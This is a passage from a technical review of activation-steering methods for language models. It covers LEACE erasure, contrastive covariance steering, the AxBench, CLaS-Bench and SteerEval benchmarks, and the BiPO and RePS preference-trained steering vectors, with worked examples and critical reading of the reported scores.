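The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. It sets no minimum size, since an admissible β can be arbitrarily small, and it doesn't cover side effects, such as a change in style when the positive texts share a style. The linear score is also a simplification, because the later layers are non-linear.

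### Removing a concept with little disturbance

Mean differences also matter for deleting a concept from activations. *LEACE* (2023), an earlier paper by Belrose and colleagues, proves that a concept is hidden from linear predictors if and only if the positive and negative activations have the same mean. Hidden here means that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss.

Many edits achieve this, and the LEACE method is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. It rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlations, removes the direction of the mean difference there, and then undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

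h → h − δ × (d·(h − μ)) / (d·δ)

where μ is the overall mean and d is the best linear detector. LEACE thus measures the concept with the detector and removes it along the mean difference.

In the example above, with μ = (0, 0), the activation (3, 1) has a detector score of 3 − 0.9 = 2.1, and LEACE changes it to (0.9, 1). The second coordinate stays the same, and the first becomes its expected value given the second. Deleting the component along δ would give (0, 1) instead. With equal numbers of positive and negative activations, the average squared change is 0.44 for LEACE and 1.25 for deletion.

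*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simple version, deleting the mean difference, causes the least disturbance if the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. The correlation of 0.9 in the example violates the last condition.

They also adapt LEACE to switch a concept to its opposite by subtracting twice as much, so (3, 1) becomes (−1.2, 1). This assumes that every text in the data contains either the concept or its opposite. That is reasonable for positive and negative sentiment but awkward for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

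If the label of each activation is known when editing it, no detector is needed. A second post by EleutherAI derives the best erasure for that case. For a balanced yes-or-no concept, it subtracts half of δ from each positive activation and adds half of δ to each negative one, which is DiffMean steering at a fixed strength. Steering towards a concept, however, means adding it to text that lacks it. Proofs about erasing a concept with the least disturbance don't show that adding δ is the least disturbing way to add a concept.

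Equal class means don't completely hide a concept either, because a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC, which depends on how examples rank (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). Suppose all negatives score 0, while nine out of ten positives score 1 and the tenth scores −9. Both classes average 0, yet a random positive outranks a random negative 90% of the time.

### Steering as a change in the model's belief

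The proofs so far concern the direction of an edit. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of its strength. The paper describes a model as if it held a belief about a hidden concept, such as the persona it should adopt. The belief is a probability, expressed as log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the concept applies to the probability that it doesn't.

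In Bayesian statistics, the log odds after seeing some evidence are the log odds before it plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt supply evidence, while steering changes the starting point:

log odds = am + b + γNᵗ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the model's initial log odds. The constants a and γ set how much steering and examples contribute, respectively. The exponent t is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

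Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model shows a behaviour 2% of the time and each unit of steering adds 2 to the log odds. The probability rises to 13% after one unit, 53% after two and 89% after three. The effect of each unit varies widely, which would explain why a steering vector can seem to do little until the behaviour suddenly dominates. Examples in the prompt shift the whole curve of probability against steering strength, so the more examples the prompt contains, the less steering is needed.

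To test this, Bigelow and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in the prompt and added difference-in-means vectors at various strengths. They fitted the four constants and predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

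The theory assumes that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, that those directions are nearly perpendicular, that each concept is either present or absent, and that the steering is moderate. *Stories in Space* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the directions are always nearly perpendicular, because steering a model for sadness in its experiments also changed the model's measured belief in anger. The predicted curve held only within a limited range of steering strengths, between −3 and 3 for the three "dark triad" personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist ones.

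Bigelow and colleagues also report that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers and had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct. The formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers.

The curve is also mathematically a logistic regression (the model behind the linear probe) with steering strength and a power of N as inputs. A good fit is therefore strong evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up in log odds, but weaker evidence that the model carries out anything like Bayesian inference. Each answer was a single word, so the experiments don't show whether the curve also describes long responses, which have to stay fluent and relevant as well as express the concept.

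### Using several directions to clean up one

A single pair of text sets is not enough to tell which part of their mean difference comes from the concept and which part comes from incidental differences in topic or style. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled texts for other concepts to distinguish the two.

Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) first averages the activations within each text. It then calculates a mean for each concept, averages these means to get a grand mean, and takes the difference δ between the target concept's mean and the grand mean.

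This alone removes much of the teacher model's style, because that style is part of nearly every mean. With 50 AxBench concepts and one set of negatives in Gemma's style, only 1/51 of the style difference remains in δ.

Next, CCS looks for directions in which the target's texts vary but those of other concepts don't. For each concept it calculates a scatter matrix S, which records how far the activations spread from the grand mean in every direction. It then forms

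A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

and takes the k directions along which A is largest, which are its leading eigenvectors. The number r sets how heavily variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. Finally, CCS keeps the part of δ that lies within these k directions and discards the rest.

For example, suppose δ = (1, 2), where the first coordinate represents the concept and the second an accidental topic that most of the target's texts share. The target's own variance is 1 on each coordinate. The average scatter of the other concepts is 1 on the first coordinate and 9 on the second, because their texts cover many topics. With r = 1 and k = 1, the direction that CCS keeps is about (0.94, 0.33), and the steering vector is about (1.5, 0.5). This reduces the topic from twice the size of the concept in δ to about a third of its size in the steering vector.

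Xenos and colleagues tested this with a planted topic. For ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. On the skewed set, the overall score of the plain difference from the grand mean fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. CCS, which had no topic labels, scored 0.543, or 88% of its score on the balanced set. A version that used topic labels to delete the topic direction scored 0.583. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction (1 if they are parallel, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.849 without the projection and 0.071 with it. This is good evidence that the projection removes the kind of contamination it is meant to.

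For this to work, the labelled data must include other concepts whose texts vary in topic and style. Someone building vectors for hundreds of concepts already has these texts, but they would have to be generated for a single vector. In a test on 20 concepts, adding 5 to 10 others gave most of the benefit, and results peaked with 20 others and declined with 50. The method also needs enough examples of each concept to estimate its scatter, and Xenos and colleagues warn that the estimates can become unstable when there are very few. CCS will also keep an accidental feature if it varies a lot within the target concept's texts and little elsewhere.

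Although there are k directions, the method adds only a single vector, and the extra directions only filter it. LoReFT, in contrast, can edit an activation along several directions at once, each by a different amount.

On AxBench concepts, with Gemma-2-9B and a Qwen model as judge, CCS scored 0.84, against 0.48 for the simple mean difference and 1.03 for prompting. Part of the gain over the mean difference came from choosing k and r separately for each concept. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, CCS scored 0.70. Prompting also scored higher than CCS on AxBench concepts with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but CCS scored higher on truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models. The comparison didn't include ReFT-r1, so it doesn't show whether a cleaned-up mean difference can match a vector trained on the model's output.

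## Comparing all methods on the same data: AxBench

AxBench gives every method the same concepts and scores the results in the same way, so that steering can be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues ran the comparison at layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Each of these four settings has its own list of 500 concepts, drawn from the feature descriptions of an SAE for that layer.

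### Three grades for each response

AxBench tests each concept on ten instructions drawn from Alpaca-Eval, a benchmark for how well models follow instructions. The model being tested replies to each instruction in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then gives each reply a separate score of 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it incorporates the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is.

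Wu and colleagues first tried asking the judge for a single grade, but it usually ignored a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected fragments about the concept and the instruction.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency grades, 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f), and it is zero if any grade is zero. In one published example, Gemma-2-9B has to explain natural selection, and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compares natural selection to a sculptor at work. Its grades are 1, 2 and 2, so it scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A weak ReFT-r1 edit produces an explanation set in a playground, with grades of 0, 2 and 1. The ordinary average of those grades is 1, but the overall score is 0 because the judge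 found no trace of the concept.

The instruction grade is lenient because the judge must consider only whether the text is on topic and ignore how informative it is. Steering with an SAE feature made Gemma describe natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic "attendees", and the response still earned a 1. A high overall score therefore means that the concept appears in fluent, on-topic text, which may not be a useful answer.

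### Choosing the strength

Steering methods need a suitable strength for each concept. As the steering factor increased, the instruction grade fell for every method. The concept grade rose and then fell in the earlier layer of each model, but mostly kept rising in the later layer.

Wu and colleagues therefore generate responses at 14 steering factors. They choose the factor with the highest overall score on five of the ten instructions and report its score on the other five. Reporting the score on the first five would have overstated how well the steering methods perform, because the highest of 14 noisy averages is usually high partly by chance.

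Five instructions are still too few to choose the factor reliably. If half of the responses at some factor score 1.2 and half score 0, the average of five responses has a standard deviation of 0.27, so a factor that is truly better by 0.1 will often lose. Testing on separate instructions stops this noise from inflating the results, but the chosen factor may not be the best one, so the reported scores are probably somewhat lower than perfect tuning would give.

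### Prompting first, with one steering method close behind on the small model

The table shows the mean overall score (from 0 to 2) in each setting and the average AUROC for concept detection. For the detection score in the prompting row, GPT-4o-mini rated whether a text contained the concept.

| Method | Steering average | Detection average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
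|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
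| SAE, feature chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Detection was the easier task. DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. They still outperformed the SAE when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept.

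Doing well at detection didn't guarantee doing well at steering. The probe scored within 0.002 of the top method in detection but ranked second to last in steering. Using labels to choose the SAE feature raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. ReFT-r1 was the only steering vector that did well at both.

How close ReFT-r1 comes to prompting depends on the model and the layer. It reaches 91% of the prompting score at layer 10 of the 2B model and 70% at layer 20. On the 9B model, the figures are 59% and 37%. The gap is wider on the 9B model because the prompting score rises from about 0.71 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1's score in its better layer stays almost the same (0.633 on the 2B model and 0.630 on the 9B).

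LoReFT gained only a little from the larger model, and LoRA lost a little. The training responses may limit these methods, though the experiments don't test this. Both methods learn from 72 texts by GPT-4o-mini whichever model they steer, whereas prompting benefits directly when the model follows instructions better.

The averages also don't show directly how often a method fails completely. A single response can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 overall, so DiffMean's average of 0.239 means at most 24% of its responses scored above zero. For ReFT-r1 the share is between 27% and 54%, and for prompting between 45% and 89%.

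Wu and colleagues also compare each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting wins 94.5% of these comparisons, LoReFT 89.0%, LoRA 82.5%, ReFT-r1 81.8% and DiffMean 58.7%. (These figures are from the paper's table. Its text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean, which don't match the table's own entries.)

The SAE is a weak baseline. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the supervised steering vector averaged 0.001, so it scored zero on practically every concept. It still had a 32% win rate against the SAE, and nearly all of that must come from ties at zero. Since a tie counts as half a win, the SAE must have scored zero on every test instruction for about 64% of the concepts.

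### How even the comparison was

AxBench counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT edits activations, and it beat LoRA, which changes the weights, in all four settings. So the results show that adding one fixed vector at every token works less well than a more flexible edit, not that activations are a worse place to intervene than weights. LoReFT's edit depends on the activation, and Wu and colleagues list four layers for it, compared with one for each steering vector.

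All three fine-tuning methods trained on the same 72 unchecked positive responses per concept, and they might do much better with thousands of checked examples. Limited computing resources restricted full fine-tuning to the first 20 concepts in each 2B setting, so its average of 0.676 is comparable only with the other methods' 2B averages, which are 0.712 for LoReFT and 0.639 for LoRA.

Tuning the strength gave steering methods an advantage over prompting. The experimenters used the judge's scores to pick the best of 14 strengths for each steering method, and the same judge then graded the test responses. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote only one prompt per concept from the concept description, optionally with examples. Prompting would probably have scored higher if the experimenters had also kept the best of 14 prompts per concept, which makes its lead over steering more convincing.

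To save computation, Wu and colleagues chose the learning rate and other training settings for ReFT-r1, the probe and the supervised steering vector by how well they detected ten concepts. Detection has little to do with steering, so these settings may also have lowered the steering scores. The supervised steering vector's score of 0.026 is therefore weak evidence against training a vector on the model's output, particularly since ReFT-r1 does much the same thing with far better results.

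AxBench also used layers for which trained SAEs were available. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean did better in the earlier layer of each model, so choosing layers freely might have raised their scores.

The prompting scores shouldn't serve as a fixed baseline for later work. A paper that copies the figure of 0.894 compares its method with one untuned prompt per concept, graded by the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Scores change with the set-up. DiffMean scored 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B with the Qwen judge that Xenos and colleagues used, compared with 0.322 and 0.158 at the two layers tested in AxBench. A new method that scores 0.5 under a new judge could therefore be no better than DiffMean.

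Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE did poorly partly because its feature descriptions are skewed towards single tokens. They also tried steering as some other researchers do, by fixing an SAE feature at a chosen value instead of adding its direction. This lowered the average score from 0.165 to 0.088.

AxBench also defends generating text without a penalty for repeated words. Steering papers often apply such a penalty, but ordinary users usually don't, and it can hide the repetition that strong edits cause. The paper concludes that steering remains "far behind" prompting and fine-tuning, and that ReFT-r1 closes part of the gap.

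They don't show how much that verdict depends on the choice of concepts. A list made up mostly of narrow, word-like concepts might favour prompting, since an instruction can name the words. Two benchmarks from 2026 use different targets, but neither includes fine-tuning, so they can only compare prompting with steering.

### Output language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares ways to make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, machine-translated from English and corrected by native speakers. For each target language, the model answers all 2,240 versions. A classifier identifies the language of each answer, and Qwen-3-8B grades its relevance. The final score, given here as a percentage, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the average relevance.

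| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English ("Respond in German") | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| DiffMean | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| DiffMean on SAE features | 42.3 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| PCA | 15.1 | 7.1 |

DiffMean beats both prompts by about 17 points on Llama, but both prompts beat DiffMean on Aya, a model built for multilingual use. The abstract's claim that DiffMean consistently outperforms the other methods is therefore true of Llama but not of Aya.

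DiffMean does about equally well on the two models. The ranking changes because Aya follows the language instruction much more reliably than Llama. Similarly, in AxBench, ReFT-r1 scores about the same on the 2B and 9B models, while prompting does better on the 9B model. In both benchmarks, whether steering looks competitive depends largely on how well the model follows prompts. All these models date from 2024, and the comparison could look different on newer ones.

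Llama's failures are sometimes extreme. It responded in English in only 3.7% of cases when instructed to do so. Since 3.1% of the questions (one in 32) were already in English, the instruction failed for almost every question in another language. DiffMean produced English 96.3% of the time, and the same instruction worked in 89.1% of cases with Aya. The instruction was a single sentence appended to the question, and *CLaS-Bench* tried only two versions of it, so a better prompt for Llama may exist.

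DiffMean also failed in some languages, mostly those with little training text. On Llama it scored 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian, while the English prompt scored 33.5, 68.7 and 80.3. A direction can only bring out a language that the model can write, but the prompt scores suggest that Llama can write some Maltese and Georgian and that the mean difference didn't capture this ability.

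Language is also close to an ideal case for DiffMean. Nearly every token in a German text is German, so a label for the whole text is correct for almost every token. The mean for each language came from 10 million tokens, more than 500 times as many as in the 144 AxBench examples for a concept. The result shows that a mean difference can control a model well when labels are nearly exact and data is plentiful, but it is weaker evidence about learning from a few dozen responses.

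In theory, linear discriminant analysis gives the best linear detector, and probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 of Llama onwards. Yet both methods were much worse than the plain mean difference at changing the language. The comparison isn't clean, because the discriminant analysis used 100,000 tokens per language and the probe 100,000 samples per class. But the result agrees with AxBench that a direction chosen to separate texts can steer poorly when added.

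### From general traits to single words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) directly tests whether the narrowness of a concept matters. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features such as redundancy. Each domain has concepts at three levels, from broad to narrow. For sentiment, examples are high enthusiasm at level 1, celebratory emphasis at level 2, and using the word "hooray" to express enthusiasm at level 3.

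Each level in each domain has eight concepts, for 72 in all. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering factor and 30 for testing. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one with the concept and one with its opposite, and kept the wording as similar as possible. Human annotators then reviewed the data. GPT-4.1-mini grades the test responses on the same three aspects as in AxBench, but from 0 to 4.

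The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains. RePS is the steering vector that Wu, Yu and colleagues train on preference pairs. The three-example prompt includes three training questions, each with both answers.

| Method | Level 1: general trait | Level 2: manner of expression | Level 3: exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
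| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| PCA | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For general traits, both DiffMean and RePS match prompting. On personality, DiffMean has a higher concept grade than the plain prompt (3.16 against 2.57) but a lower instruction-following grade (3.28 against 3.83). At level 2 both vectors fall behind prompting, and at level 3 DiffMean does barely better than no steering.

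The strengths chosen for level 3 help explain this collapse. For seven of the eight personality concepts, the best DiffMean factor on Gemma was 1, the lowest in the results. Stronger edits evidently did more harm than good, so the tuning procedure chose very weak steering. This is plausible, because using "hooray" once in a paragraph requires an edit that matters at one point, while a constant vector pushes towards the word at every token.

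Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B show the same decline, but on these models the labelled examples also improved prompting. At level 1, RePS and the plain prompt score about the same (2.79 and 2.75 on Qwen, 2.87 and 2.85 on Llama). Adding three examples raises the prompt's score to 3.08 on Qwen and 3.33 on Llama. Someone who already has labelled responses can therefore put a few of them in a prompt, which worked better on these two models than training a vector on 70 pairs.

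Xu and colleagues suggest that fine-grained concepts help explain why prompting dominates AxBench. Their results support this, though most AxBench concepts are less strict than a required word. For example, the concept "terms related to root in mathematical contexts" leaves the model many words to choose from. DiffMean's scores on AxBench are low but not close to zero.

Both benchmarks apply DiffMean at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which also allows a more direct comparison. DiffMean reaches 16% of the maximum score in AxBench and 75% for SteerEval's general traits. Some of the difference comes from SteerEval's questions, which suit the concepts so well that the unsteered model already gets 30%. Unlike AxBench's training examples, SteerEval's matched pairs also cancel most differences in subject and style. Since the formula, model and layer are the same, DiffMean's low score in AxBench can't be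 a fixed property of the method.

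## Training on preferences between two responses

The supervised steering vector, which came last in AxBench, learned only from responses that contain the concept. Preference training adds a second response to the same instruction, without the concept, and adjusts the vector to make the first response more likely relative to the second. Any effect that makes both responses more likely by the same amount cancels out.

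In one example, the instruction asks what a fixed asset is in finance, and the concept is biochemical compounds. The winning response compares a fixed asset to a protein structure, while the losing response gives the textbook definition.

In the pairs that Wu, Yu and colleagues built, GPT-4o-mini wrote the winning responses and the model being steered wrote the losing ones, so the differences in style between the two models don't cancel out across pairs. In a pair about the noble houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the winner is a paragraph of gambling metaphors and the loser is a plain list of ten names. A vector could partly fit this preference by favouring prose over lists.

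### BiPO: progress relative to the original model

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained steering vectors on preferences between two responses because they doubted that mean differences in activations capture what a model will write. Panickssery and colleagues had computed such differences at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions. Cao and colleagues took one of these questions, appended the letter of the answer that kept a gold find secret, added the wealth-seeking vector and let Llama-2-7b-chat continue. The model recommended honesty instead, so the activation at the letter evidently didn't represent a commitment to that answer.

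Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), adapts a technique for fine-tuning weights on preferences called direct preference optimization. For a question q, it compares a target response r_T with an opposite response r_O:

gain(r) = log p(r | q; h ← h + dv) − log p(r | q)

loss = −log σ(dβ × [gain(r_T) − gain(r_O)])

Here v is the steering vector, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, typically 0.1. At each step, d is randomly set to +1 or −1. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector and treats the other response as the preferred one, so the same vector is trained to work in both directions.

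Suppose the original model gives the target response a log probability of −90 and the opposite response −30. If adding v changes these to −70 and −35, the gains are 20 and −5, and the loss falls from 0.69 to −log σ(0.1 × 25) = 0.08. The loss is now close to zero, but the steered model still assigns the opposite response a far higher probability. BiPO measures progress relative to the original model, so the training signal here weakens before the target response becomes the more likely one.

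That was enough to steer personality traits. GPT-4 graded Llama-2-7b-chat's answers from 1 to 4 for power-seeking, and the average was 1.67 without the power-seeking vector, 2.38 with it added and 1.20 with it subtracted. Adding a wealth-seeking vector as well raised the average to 2.67. The vectors also worked on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, including one tested in Chinese.

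*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO on Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, training on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding responses. *YaPO* (2026) found that BiPO's accuracy oscillated during training. However, BiPO's vectors still worked at large multipliers, while mean-difference vectors often failed abruptly once the multiplier exceeded 0.5.

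### RePS: the same comparison without the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), which drops the original model as the point of comparison. They argue that users often want behaviour the original model would almost never produce, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. An objective that keeps the steered model close to the original then works against the user's aim.

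RePS instead compares the two responses under the steered model alone. Let yᶜ be the response with the concept, y the one without, and |y| the number of tokens in y. The first half of the objective is

Δ⁺ = β⁺ × log p_steered(yᶜ | x) / |yᶜ| − log p_steered(y | x) / |y|

**Length normalisation** divides the log probability of a response by its number of tokens. The log probability is a sum over tokens, so without this division, long responses can dominate training. For example, *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trained vectors on tutors' dialogues with a BiPO-like objective that did not divide by length, and the steered model wrote longer turns.

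**Extra weight for unlikely responses** comes from β⁺, which is log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x) under the original model, or 1 if that difference is smaller than 1. RePS still uses the original model, but only to set this weight. The less likely the original model was to write the response with the concept, the more weight that response gets.

In the example above, suppose the response with the concept has 60 tokens and the other has 50. Then β⁺ = −30 − (−90) = 60. Steering changes Δ⁺ from −89.4 to −69.3, so the loss for this half, −log σ(Δ⁺), falls from 89.4 to 69.3. BiPO's loss had nearly vanished at this point, but this loss still pushes the vector as strongly as it did at the start.

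But making the winning response more likely accounted for 20 of the 20.1 drop in the loss, and making the losing one less likely accounted for only 0.1. With a weight this large, the first half of RePS is close to ordinary imitation that concentrates on the least likely responses. This assumes that β⁺ uses the probabilities of whole responses, as in the printed formula. If it used per-token averages, β⁺ would be 1 in this example and the two responses would have equal weight.

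**Removal of the direction** is the second half. Training deletes whatever part of the activation points along w:

h → h − (ReLU(h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with w is zero. If h·w is zero or negative, the activation stays the same. Under this edit, the winner is the response without the concept. The difference Δ⁻ has the same form as Δ⁺ with the responses swapped, and its extra weight is usually 1. The full loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). Removal suits a concept without an opposite, like the Golden Gate Bridge, better than BiPO's subtraction does.

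With **sampling of steering factors**, each training step multiplies w by a factor drawn at random from ten values, which range from 2 to 20 for Gemma-2 and from 20 to 200 for Gemma-3. Earlier work trained with a fixed factor of 1, which fails to produce effective vectors according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*.

The reason is mostly scale. Activations in the middle layers are long, so a short edit has little effect on them. The vectors in these experiments reached a length of about 20 to 30, and Wu, Yu and colleagues chose factors that would bring the edit to the typical length of an activation. A larger factor also speeds up learning, because a small change in w then moves the activation much further. In their tuning runs, sampling made the scores vary much less between configurations.

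### Most of the gain came without preferences

Factor sampling works with any objective, so Wu, Yu and colleagues also used it to retrain a vector by imitation alone. The table compares single vectors on AxBench's concepts. The first row is the supervised steering vector from the original benchmark.

| Training | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original AxBench | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
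| Imitation, sampled factors and new tuning | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the new recipe raised the imitation vector's score from 0.024 to 0.788, and RePS added another 0.104. So 88% of the improvement required no new kind of label. In the other three settings, the share was between 86% and 94%.

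The tuning also changed, so it is unclear how much of that is due to factor sampling. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran 72 configurations for each method and objective and chose among them by steering score, whereas AxBench chose by detection. They don't report an imitation vector's score with the new tuning and a fixed factor.

The retrained imitation vector also beats ReFT-r1 in all four settings, for example by 0.788 to 0.630 at layer 20 of the 9B model. AxBench suggested that learning detection and steering together might be the key to progress. This vector has no detector, so that explanation now looks doubtful, although nobody retuned ReFT-r1 in the same way.

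The benefit of preferences is smaller but probably real. Each result comes from one random seed, and the best scores of repeated runs differed by up to 0.05. That is more than RePS gained at layer 20 of the 2B model or layer 31 of the 9B model. However, the RePS vector outscored the imitation vector in every setting, including the two larger models discussed below. RePS also improved LoRA in all six settings but LoReFT in only four, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is slightly too strong.

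BiPO scored below even DiffMean at layer 20 of the 9B model (0.217 against 0.322). Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute its weakness to the reference model, which fits the arithmetic above. But they trained BiPO only with a factor of 1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between BiPO and RePS comes from the objective and how much from factor sampling.

### What preferences change in the vector

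For the same concept, vectors trained with RePS and by imitation point in similar directions and promote similar words when projected onto the model's vocabulary. However, at a steering factor of 40 for the concept of enjoyable experiences, the RePS vector produced broken but recognisable phrases about joyful gatherings, while the imitation vector produced strings of commas and single words. Wu, Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that RePS encodes whole sequences more than individual words. But the judge's fluency grades fell in much the same way for both. The imitation vectors were better at detecting concepts.

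Vectors can differ more than this and still act through the same parts of a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B from mean differences, by imitation and from preferences. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, Cheng and colleagues looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between model components that reproduces at least 85% of the steering effect.

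About a tenth of the connections after the steered layer was enough to recover most of the steering effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and a circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. For refusal, at least, preference training seems to produce a different vector that acts through the same mechanism. Chat models have already learned to refuse, so it is an open question whether this also holds for unusual concepts like those in AxBench.

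Training on preferences doesn't give a single vector more capacity either. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) applied fixed vectors to UltraFeedback, a varied collection of judgements about which of two responses is better. The best vector reduced the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, but a method that adapts its edit to the context reduced it much further. The paper argues that BiPO would meet the same limit as the fixed vectors, but this is an inference because the vectors it tested were averages. The inference is plausible, since "better" can mean shorter in one conversation and more detailed in the next.

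### Larger models

On Gemma-3-12B, the RePS vector scored 1.230 and prompting scored 1.486, so the vector reached 83% of the prompting score. On Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 1.269 and 1.547, or 82%. These percentages are about the same as at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (83%). Both methods scored much higher than on Gemma-2, but three changes in the set-up make the scores hard to compare.

First, the models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. In a test of prompting, scores rose with the length limit for almost every model, and Wu, Yu and colleagues chose the limit with the best average score. They also noticed that training without the end-of-response token gave high scores, perhaps because the judge tends to score longer answers higher.

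Second, to save computation, they used only 100 concepts, all from the list for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

The third change was to use only general requests as training instructions for Gemma-3. AxBench trains a mathematical concept on mathematical questions but tests every concept on general requests, which penalises methods that need training. The change should help the vectors and leave prompting unaffected.

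The advantage of preferences almost disappeared on the larger models. Imitation vectors scored 1.219 on the 12B model and 1.228 on the 27B model, 0.011 and 0.041 below RePS. More flexible edits did worse than a single vector. Trained with RePS, LoRA scored 0.950 and 0.982, and LoReFT, the best alternative to prompting in the original AxBench, scored 0.651 and 0.436. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that these two methods needed more tuning than they could do.

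In Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, first author on the RePS paper, describes the new steering methods as promising but not breakthroughs. He argues for RePS mainly as a way to keep concepts out of a model's responses.

### Keeping a concept out

In the suppression test, a language model rewrote ordinary requests so that they called for a concept, and the method under test had to keep that concept out of the response. The score reverses AxBench's concept grade, so that a response without the concept gets 2, and combines the reversed grade with the usual grades for relevance and fluency. The prompting method used a system prompt with an instruction to avoid the concept. For the vectors, the experimenters used negative steering factors, although RePS had trained on removal instead.

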